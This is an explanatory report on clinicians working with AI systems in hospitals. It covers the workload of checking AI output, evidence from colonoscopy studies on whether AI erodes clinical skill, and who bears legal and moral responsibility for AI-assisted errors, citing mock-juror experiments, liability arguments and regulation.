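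Simulation training would let teams practise with an AI system that makes mistakes, without risk to patients. Shaikh and Eppich recommend briefing teams beforehand on the system's role and limits, exposing them to its errors and discussing afterwards how they responded. They acknowledge that existing tools for assessing teamwork don't measure these skills, and that researchers still need to find out whether the training carries over to real wards.

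All of these measures take time. An extra two minutes of conversation for each of 20 patients adds 40 minutes to a shift change. If the omission detector flags ten sentences per patient, someone has to read 200 sentences, which takes about 17 minutes at five seconds each. In Lin and colleagues' test, 44% of the flagged sentences were not meaningful omissions in either clinician's view. AI documentation may not save enough time to make up for this. Bang's review found less effort and exhaustion among clinicians who used AI scribes, most of whom were volunteers, but the two studies it could combine on documentation time showed no clear saving.

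Extra calls and alerts also interrupt people, and Bishop and colleagues point out that interrupted workers forget the less prominent parts of what they were doing. A nurse who phones the doctor to confirm a routine summary may make the doctor forget another patient's blood test. A ward could reserve the full spoken handover for patients who are unstable or whose diagnosis is still open, and use a short written one for the rest. The day doctor should choose which patients need the spoken handover, because an AI summary that leaves out the doubt about a diagnosis will make an open case look settled.

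## Does using AI erode the skill needed to check it?

Most of the safeguards described so far need a clinician who can tell when an AI output is wrong. The day doctor can add back the uncertainty missing from an AI summary only because they know how pneumonia and heart failure differ at the bedside. If years of working with AI weaken that knowledge, clinicians will catch fewer errors at sign-off than they did when the hospital introduced it.

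### Losing a skill, never gaining it, or learning it wrongly

Berzin and Topol described three such risks in *The Lancet* in 2025, and Greengrass builds on their terms. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a clinician already had. For example, a doctor who has spent 20 years telling pneumonia from heart failure starts using an LLM's list of diagnoses at the beginning of each case, and eventually checks the patient's ankles for swelling only if the list includes a heart problem. Never-skilling means never acquiring the skill, as when a junior doctor has had such a list since their first day on the ward and can't write one without the LLM.

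Mis-skilling means learning errors from the AI system. Suppose the X-ray software often labels fluid from heart failure as pneumonia. A doctor who trusts the labels may come to think that kind of shadow is typical of pneumonia, and will then make the same mistake in a hospital that doesn't have the software.

Never-skilling can also affect senior clinicians. Doctors recognise diseases partly through illness scripts, mental summaries of how each disease usually presents, and even a consultant has no good script for a disease they have never seen. If an LLM names the disease before the consultant has worked through the alternatives, the patient may get the right treatment, but the consultant may not recognise the next case. Greengrass suspects that clinicians seek the most help with unfamiliar cases, which are also the ones they could learn the most from, but nobody has yet tested this.

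### Why the loss is hard to see

A doctor without AI has to recall possible diagnoses, compare them with the findings and work out which test would separate them, and so practises these skills. A doctor who reads an AI's finished list of diagnoses only has to judge whether it looks reasonable, which exercises memory much less. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators, and research on learning suggests that people remember information better when they have had to work to retrieve it.

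Good results with AI can hide a decline in a doctor's ability to check it. Suppose an AI system is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor catches 60 of its 100 errors without ever wrongly overruling it. Together they are right about 960 patients. Two years later, the doctor catches only 40 of the 100 errors, and they are right about 940. A hospital might easily overlook the fall in overall accuracy from 96% to 94%, but the number of errors the doctor misses has risen by half, from 40 to 60.

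Clinicians may not notice their skills declining. Greengrass cites a study of difficult eye cases in which clinicians became more confident and found the work easier with a conversational AI system, even when they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The closest evidence of a hidden loss of skill comes from school mathematics, where pupils with unrestricted access to AI did better in practice sessions but worse once they no longer had it. These pupils were learning new material under controlled conditions, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors.

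### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software helps by marking possible growths on the screen.

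*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The investigators compared procedures from the three months before the introduction with procedures on AI-free days in the three months after it, excluding the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

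In colonoscopies performed without AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the software was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89).

| Centre | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, on AI-free days | Change in percentage points |
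|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All four | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

Most of the fall came from the two centres that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced the software to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The investigators could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients in the main comparison had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no record of how long the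 endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the examinations had become more hurried.

Another result makes the fall harder to interpret. With the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had it. They may have lost so much skill that the software only partly made up for it. But the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI even if nobody had lost any skill. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

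If the loss was real, it seems to have mainly affected less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. That would be a lapse of attention, which might end soon after the AI is removed, whereas someone who has lost a skill has to relearn it.

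Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). The investigators described the study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling and treats the result as an early signal.

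### Studies that found no lasting loss

The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

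| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times those at the start (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That is consistent with a final detection rate of about 23% to 31%, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

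The less experienced group's detection rate seems to have stayed partly raised, but this result is harder to interpret because two endoscopists with above-average detection did just over half of the final procedures. Once the analysis accounted for who did each procedure, the odds of detection were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement with AI to last, but the data don't show that it did. The software apparently helped these endoscopists find more polyps without teaching them to find more by themselves.

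A small loss could also be hidden in those figures. The less experienced group's patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make finding a polyp more likely, and the reported odds don't adjust for them. These endoscopists had also gained an average of about 17 months' experience between the first and last phases, and might have improved more without the software. A comparison group that never used AI would have shown whether that was the case. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the endoscopists estimated polyp size by eye.

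Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. If AI weakens attention only while people are used to having it, the effect could fade after its removal. But a Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 endoscopists at one centre for three years, with the software in half of the rooms. The endoscopists worked both with and without it throughout, much as in Poland, yet their detection without AI did not decline. Those with high detection rates at the start continued to improve without AI, while the others showed no significant change.

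Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, dispute the reassuring reading of the Japanese data. They point out that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the procedures without AI, and suggest that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese investigators count 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and argue that the patients probably differed in ways they hadn't measured. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so endoscopists would be unlikely to overlook many of them. This dispute concerns what endoscopists miss while using the software, not whether they lose skill over time, but it shows that the adenoma detection rate can stay steady while the kinds of growths they find change.

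### Do clinicians need to keep every skill?

Medicine has given up skills before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade told a conference he used to worry that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they no longer need to, because they can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

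This is one surgeon's recollection, without figures on how often patients still need the older operation, but the general point is fair, because a hospital that tried to preserve every old skill would have less time to teach new ones. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They describe "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists who rely on the software to spot growths pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI system is absent or misleading. The Polish figures show little sign of a benefit so far, because detection with AI was no higher than before it arrived.

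The surgical comparison is imperfect because a doctor who relies on AI for diagnosis may lose the ability to recognise that anything is wrong. A keyhole surgeon may have lost one way of responding to trouble, but still performs the operation and can see bleeding on the screen.

Some skills are needed only to do a task, and others are needed to check it. The nurse in the earlier insulin example could safely forget how to calculate a dose by hand if the software always did the sum correctly, but would still need to know how much of the dose was for a meal. Learning to estimate doses would also help the nurse catch gross errors, and would take less practice than exact calculation.

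In colonoscopy, the skill of finding polyps overlaps more with the skill of checking the software. If the software marks a harmless fold of the bowel, the endoscopist only has to judge the marked area. To find a polyp that the software has missed, they must search the bowel as carefully as if the software were off. Similarly, a doctor can reject a wrong entry in an LLM's list of diagnoses by comparing it with the patient, but can notice a missing diagnosis only by thinking of it independently.

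The colonoscopy studies measured how well endoscopists found polyps with the software off. That is directly relevant to software breakdowns and a reasonable indication of how well endoscopists could catch what the software misses. The studies did not test how well endoscopists rejected the software's false marks, or how often they caught polyps the software missed while it was on. Researchers could test both by showing endoscopists recorded procedures with known AI errors, before and after several months of using the software.

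### Greengrass's proposal

Greengrass's framework, called BRACE (Bounded Reciprocal Adaptation for Clinician Engagement), is meant to give clinicians enough AI help for safe care while leaving them enough of the reasoning to keep their skills. It combines support at three levels:

- Within a case, the system shows what is uncertain, keeps a record of diagnoses the clinician has set aside, and sometimes asks for a check.
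- Across cases, it adjusts its help to how the clinician has recently worked on similar cases, and offers optional review and practice.
- At the level of the institution, rules keep the learning record away from managers and send clinicians' reports of AI errors to expert review.

Suppose a patient has chest pain that gets worse with each breath. Before the system shows its list of possible diagnoses, it prompts the doctor to write down their own, along with the findings that would distinguish them and the doctor's level of confidence. The doctor can decline. If the patient is unstable or the case is urgent, the system shows everything immediately.

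The central hypothesis is that the amount and type of reasoning a clinician does during AI-supported cases will predict how well they later perform without AI. To test this, Greengrass would record what clinicians do in ordinary use, such as how often they verify an output after the system has flagged uncertainty. Clinicians would also take periodic tests without AI, and researchers would compare each person's results with their own earlier ones. The analysis would have to account for case difficulty, since clinicians get more help with hard cases and may do worse on similar ones later simply because those cases are hard.

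Greengrass also proposes ways to distinguish the three kinds of skill problem. A doctor who has lost a skill and one who never had it may get the same score, but the first should learn it faster, because forgotten knowledge usually leaves some trace. To detect mis-skilling, researchers would expose clinicians to a known AI error under controlled conditions and later check whether they repeat it in a similar case without AI.

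Nobody has validated BRACE. It draws mainly on research in psychology and automation, and its signals and thresholds for giving more or less help still need testing. It also excludes manual procedures and purely visual tasks, so the colonoscopy studies are at best indirect evidence for it. The learning part is voluntary, and the clinicians who take part may be those who were already careful to keep their skills.

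### What might keep the skills in use

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of ordinary work or simulation without AI, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Regular unaided work may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish study, endoscopists still worked without AI in 47% of their procedures after the software arrived, so if AI caused the fall in detection, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Endoscopists may also need feedback, for example by reviewing recorded procedures to learn which polyps they missed.

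Audits would be useful, but slow to reveal one clinician's loss of skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need roughly 800 unaided procedures by the same endoscopist before AI was introduced and 800 after. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 40 in each period. Hospitals would therefore have to pool results across staff or use standard test cases. They would also have to decide who sees the results. Greengrass would let managers see only grouped, anonymous findings, because clinicians who fear for their jobs may hide their doubts. Under that rule, a hospital could learn that its staff are losing skill, but couldn't use the findings to identify a doctor who can no longer check the software safely.

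Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI output still have to recall and compare diagnoses, so this approach addresses the suspected cause of skill loss more directly than an occasional day without AI. It suits written diagnosis better than colonoscopy, where the marks appear immediately and an endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel first without the software and then with it. Everett and colleagues compared answering before and after seeing the AI output, but they judged the quality of the answers on the day. Their comparison doesn't show which order preserves skill over months. Busy clinicians may also type the first diagnosis that comes to mind just to reach the AI output. As with the insulin doses, a ward could ask clinicians to answer first in only a sample of cases, but the sample should include types of case the doctor rarely sees.

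Greengrass cites a proposal that trainees establish a skill before they start using AI. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular AI-free sessions, formal tests of competence and specific teaching on flat polyps that are easy to miss. If the number of procedures alone decided when trainees could start using AI, the threshold would have to be fairly high, because earlier research cited by Pedersen and colleagues suggests that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach adequate detection. Trainees also learn at different speeds, so a test without AI would be a better criterion.

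Delaying AI for trainees has a drawback, because they seem to benefit from it most. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight more patients per 100 with the software than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore recommend giving trainees priority for it. A training programme could give trainees AI and still build their unaided skill by having them examine patients with AI under supervision and practise without it on recorded procedures, where a missed polyp harms no one.

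## Who is responsible for a shared decision?

A doctor who lacks the practice or the time to catch an AI system's mistake may still be held responsible for it. In an invented case, a man takes a blood thinner that his kidneys help clear from his body, and his kidney function has been getting worse. An AI system recommends his usual dose based on last year's kidney test, although a newer result is in another part of his record. The hospital schedules 20 minutes for his doctor to approve 60 such recommendations. The doctor approves this one after 20 seconds, and two weeks later the man has a serious bleed.

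People who ask who is responsible for the bleed may mean four different things.

| Kind of responsibility | What it concerns | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whose actions contributed to the harm | The developer's, the hospital managers' and the doctor's |
| Moral | Who deserves blame, given what they knew and could have done | Depends on whether the doctor could have taken longer, and whether the managers and the developer knew of the danger |
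| Professional | Who fell short of the standards of their profession | The doctor's regulator could investigate the 20-second review |
| Legal | Who has to pay compensation or face a penalty | Depends on the country and on what the patient can prove |

The answers can differ. If the man had not bled, the doctor would have been just as careless, but the man would have had no injury to sue over. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a malpractice claim in the United States and Germany generally requires a duty of care, a breach of it and an injury that the breach caused. If the doctor had warned the managers that 20 seconds was too short, much of the moral blame would shift to them, although the doctor's signature would still be one of the causes of the bleeding.

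### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had only limited control over what happened. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the blockage that workers were trying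 to clear when the accident began. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error.

Elish argues that the public story was mostly about the operators' mistakes and much less about the people who had designed the control room and neglected the maintenance. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. The doctor in the invented case is in much the same position. "Doctor approved wrong dose" is true, but it leaves out the old test result and the schedule.

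The human operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Investigators had also spent months studying the causes before the story became public. Clinicians who sign off AI outputs are more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because they usually could have found the error if they had looked in the right place for long enough.

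Elish relied mostly on press coverage to study how people assign blame, not who pays compensation. Later surveys suggest that the public does tend to blame the clinician first. According to *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions.

### The liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, make a related argument about the law in England and Wales. A liability sink takes up legal liability as a heat sink takes up heat. Their argument has roughly five steps:

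1. A clinician makes the final decision, and may be legally accountable for it even if an AI system recommended it.
2. The clinician has little control over the recommendation. They can accept it or replace it, but they may not know how the system produced it or that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups.
3. Checking is hard, because people monitor automation poorly and are prone to automation bias.
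4. Suing the developer is harder than suing the clinician. The patient has to identify a defect in complex software and prove it. The relevant law dates from 1987 and doesn't seem to cover software supplied without hardware.
5. Patients will therefore sue the clinician and the clinician's employer. The clinician can try to recover some of the money from the developer, but faces the same problems of proof, and the developer's contract may rule it out.

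They conclude that clinicians will carry liability for errors they could do little to prevent.

The fourth step is the best supported, at least for English law as it stood in early 2024. The second step varies a lot from case to case. A doctor can't inspect the training of an X-ray model, but the doctor in the blood thinner case could have opened the new kidney result. That doctor mainly lacked time, which the hospital controlled.

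In England, the employer of a clinician who becomes a "liability sink" usually pays the damages, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability). Lawton and colleagues accept this, but point out that a court must first find the clinician at fault. That finding can damage a career, and clinicians involved in serious incidents sometimes suffer depression or post-traumatic stress even when the organisation was mostly to blame. Tom Lawton, who runs clinical AI at an English hospital trust, declares his own potential liability as a competing interest.

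So far the argument is mostly a prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service (NHS) in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, has also received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. It will probably take years to find out who pays.

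In a survey on AI systems that prescribe, *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) found that the overriding concern in the free-text answers was that liability would fall unfairly on the clinician. Some respondents wanted extra pay if they had to carry it. Mondaq's *doctors bots and the buck* reports that Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, has called for law reform. The organisation has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but the dilemma it describes is real, because a clinician could face a claim either for rejecting good AI advice or for following bad advice.

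### Why keep a named professional?

The usual view is that somebody has to be answerable, and a clinician is the best candidate. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) describes how the NHS holds clinicians to account. Every patient admitted to hospital has a named consultant. Doctors need a licence, follow professional standards and can face disciplinary proceedings after a complaint. Senior doctors question junior ones about their reasoning before accepting a plan.

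These arrangements do protect patients. The man who bled can ask for an explanation from someone who can change his treatment today, whereas a complaint to a software company might take months. A doctor who expects to explain a decision also has a reason to think about it first. If nobody in the hospital were answerable, managers could cut the review from 20 seconds to five and no one would have a strong reason to object.

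In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, Rattan (2025) sets out the same case for sign-off, that people bring judgement, context and accountability, and then questions part of it. Rattan, who advises Medical Protection, notes that clinicians are biased, tired and rushed, and that they may become the weaker link as AI improves. He still considers them essential for now, partly because patients need to discuss uncertainty and give consent. His doubts are much more about judgement than accountability, and a doctor can be fully accountable for a check that almost never finds anything.

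The reply therefore justifies naming a clinician, but not making that clinician the only person accountable. A hospital could name the doctor who approved the dose, the manager who set the schedule and the person who decided the software was safe to install. Morgan and colleagues note that liability in clinical teams can already be divided this way, with each professional potentially liable for their part of a joint decision.

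### Other ways to allocate liability

Liability could fall on the developer, the hospital, several parties at once or an insurance fund. Each option creates different incentives to prevent accidents.

Developer liability makes most sense where the software acts alone or has a fault that a clinician could not reasonably find. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that the manufacturer's share of liability should grow as systems make more judgements without human supervision. Developers can fix a fault for every hospital at once, which no individual doctor can do. But they can't control how a hospital uses the product, and a developer who has to pay for every error may restrict the software to easy cases or add too many warnings to its output.

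Hospital liability suits the blood thinner case better, because the hospital bought the software, connected it to the records and set the pace of review. Patients in England can already sue a hospital for its own failures, such as poor staff training. According to Lawton and colleagues, patients seldom rely on such a claim alone, because a claim against the doctor needs less evidence and the hospital pays for it anyway. The drawback is that a court can then award compensation without examining the schedule.

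Under shared liability, a court might hold the hospital 50% liable, the developer 30% and the doctor 20%. Dividing liability this way fits the facts of most cases, but the experts needed to establish the shares could cost more than a small claim is worth.

Insurance can avoid some of that cost. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to pool the risk, with premiums based on the expected harm. As an invented example, suppose hospitals use a system for a million decisions a year and it contributes to 20 injuries costing £100,000 each. A fund could cover them for £2 per decision. If the fund paid without proof of fault, the man who bled would not have to show whose mistake mattered most. But a flat charge would weaken the incentive to improve, so a developer whose software causes more injuries, or a hospital that allows less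 time for review, should pay more. Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, want these arrangements in place before hospitals adopt the AI systems. This is sensible because the parties will find it much harder to agree after an injury.

Lawton and colleagues also suggest that the software could predict the effect of each treatment instead of recommending one, such as insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician and patient could then decide together. The clinician would have a better reason to accept liability for such a decision, but would still depend on the predictions being right.

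### What mock jurors think

Verdicts are scarce because most malpractice cases settle and the rest take years, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. These judgements matter for settlements too, because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran the first such experiment in March 2020 (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed or overruled it. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with Americans, Germans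 and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts and don't use lay juries in these cases.

The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received. A higher rating means the doctor seemed more reasonable and less liable.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
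|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults (2020) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults (2023) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults (2023) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians (2023–24) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Participants in all four groups rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI system had recommended it, although two of the eight differences could be due to chance (the standard dose for German physicians and the unusual dose for German adults). They rated overruling the AI system to give the standard dose as no more reasonable than following its advice to give the unusual dose. These ratings don't support legal scholars' warning that doctors would increase their risk by following unusual AI advice.

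Tobia and colleagues predicted that jurors would more strongly favour following AI advice as its use spread. Among Americans, this preference seems to have weakened. Agreement with the AI raised jurors' ratings by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, for both doses. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the 2023 study excluded a larger share of its participants for failing checks or not finishing. Both studies used a single cancer case in which the patient always came to harm, and participants did not hear opposing experts or discuss the case with other jurors.

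In radiology the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI system looks larger. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one of the two cases, which involved bleeding in the brain, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned. Half did when the AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the system had found it. When both had missed the bleeding and participants learned how often the system's negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient was a third instead of half.

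The same team then tested whether the way radiologists work affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the study, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read that an AI system had correctly flagged a brain scan and that the radiologist had seen no bleeding. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other they read it both before and after. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when the radiologist read it twice.

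In both versions, the radiologist gave the same wrong answer and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The first reading apparently persuaded some participants that the radiologist had done their own work. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to have clinicians form an opinion before they see the AI output. They could also abuse the finding, for example by adding a five-second first look that would impress a jury without detecting anything. None of these experiments tested how jurors would judge a 20-second review, or whether they would blame the hospital for it.

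### How fear of blame changes care

A radiologist who knows about these results has a reason to agree with the AI system even when it is probably wrong. Suppose it flags 100 scans that the radiologist considers normal, and one of them really shows a bleed. If the radiologist overrules all 100 flags, 99 patients avoid a needless test, but the radiologist gets no credit from them. The patient with the bleed can sue and tell a jury that the software found it. Ordering another test for all 100 patients removes that risk. It may also be the right medical decision if the test is quick and safe and a missed bleed could kill. But fear of a lawsuit can lead the radiologist to order tests that the patients' interests don't justify.

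Grayson Baird, one of the investigators, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to anxiety and follow-up tests for patients. Doctors call this defensive medicine, which long predates AI. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (2026) cites an estimate that about three-quarters of physicians worldwide practise some form of it.

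Interviews show how AI could add to physicians' legal worries. All ten physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that relying uncritically on an AI system could count as negligence. Several already consulted other specialists or kept to institutional guidelines partly for legal protection. One worried about the legal effect of having to record whether they accepted or rejected each recommendation. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors raised the example of software that flags a patient as a suicide risk when the psychiatrist, after talking to the patient, disagrees.

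Little direct evidence shows that such fears have made clinicians more compliant. In the studies of diagnosis described earlier, clinicians often rejected correct AI answers. But nobody could sue them over those decisions, so the studies may understate the pressure to comply on a real ward. That pressure could also grow. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports an emerging view that a doctor who ignores an AI tool could be negligent once the tool is part of standard care.

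Stricter liability may not always make physicians more cautious about AI. In an economic model, *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) finds that physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they fear the consequences, and too much when it is high, because high liability leads the developer to make the system more accurate. This finding is theoretical and not based on clinical data.

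Good records could reduce the pressure. Sokol recommends that clinicians write down why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. A note such as "Scan reviewed before AI result, flagged area is an old scar" would help a radiologist explain a disagreement years later. Writing it takes perhaps 15 seconds, which would have used up most of the time the doctor in the blood thinner case had.

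### What the rules require

Most rules on medical AI require hospitals to have human oversight but do not require evidence that the oversight catches errors.

The European Union's AI Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk and covers human oversight in Article 14. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) explains that the Act makes continuing human oversight a condition of using such systems and requires monitoring after they reach the market. The Act doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the clinician, the developer and the institution when a patient comes to harm. Monitoring could reveal that an AI system often makes mistakes, but a hospital would also have to record how many of those mistakes its staff caught to know whether the oversight worked. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus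 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support addresses a clinician's ability to review the basis of a recommendation, which depends largely on what the software shows. But even if the screen listed the date of the kidney test, the doctor in the blood thinner case might not have had time to read it.

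England has a simpler professional rule. Lawton and colleagues report that NHS guidance requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision. As they describe it, a 20-second approval would comply. If the man sued, a court would apply the Bolam test. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* explains that this test depends on whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way. Because the test compares the doctor with other doctors, the doctor might have a better defence if hospitals everywhere allowed 20 seconds, even though patients would be no safer.

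Utah's agreement on automated prescription renewals comes closer to requiring evidence, because physicians must review a set number of patients' renewals before the chatbot can renew prescriptions without prior approval. Those reviews test the chatbot, but to test the physicians as well, the state would need to know how many unsafe renewals they had approved.

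## How can the risk of the whole team be assessed and reduced?

Counting the errors that reviewers approve is only part of assessing the risk of a clinician and an AI system working together. Engineers who assess medical devices usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of these devices. The table applies the standard's main terms to an invented hospital where an LLM drafts prescriptions and doctors sign them off.

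| Term | Meaning | At this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | A draft with ten times the right dose of morphine |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose someone to the hazard | A doctor signs the draft and a nurse prepares the injection |
| Harm | Injury or damage, here to a patient's health | The patient stops breathing |
| Severity | How bad the harm could be | Death |
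| Likelihood | How probable the harm is | Depends on how often such drafts occur, how often staff stop them and how often the dose injures someone |
| Safeguard (the standard's term is "risk control") | Anything that lowers the likelihood or the severity | A pump that can't deliver more than a set dose |

Risk combines likelihood and severity, so the hospital can tolerate far more spelling mistakes on labels than errors in morphine doses.

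These terms are easy to apply to a pump that breaks, but harm can also occur when nothing has broken. Suppose an LLM drafts the usual dose of a drug that the kidneys clear from the body, for a patient whose kidneys work poorly. The LLM's developer expected doctors to check kidney function, but the doctor thinks the LLM has already done so. The LLM works as its developer intended and the doctor reads the draft carefully, yet the patient gets too much. Testing the LLM alone would not reveal this hazard, because it comes from the developer and the doctor each assuming that the other side does the check.

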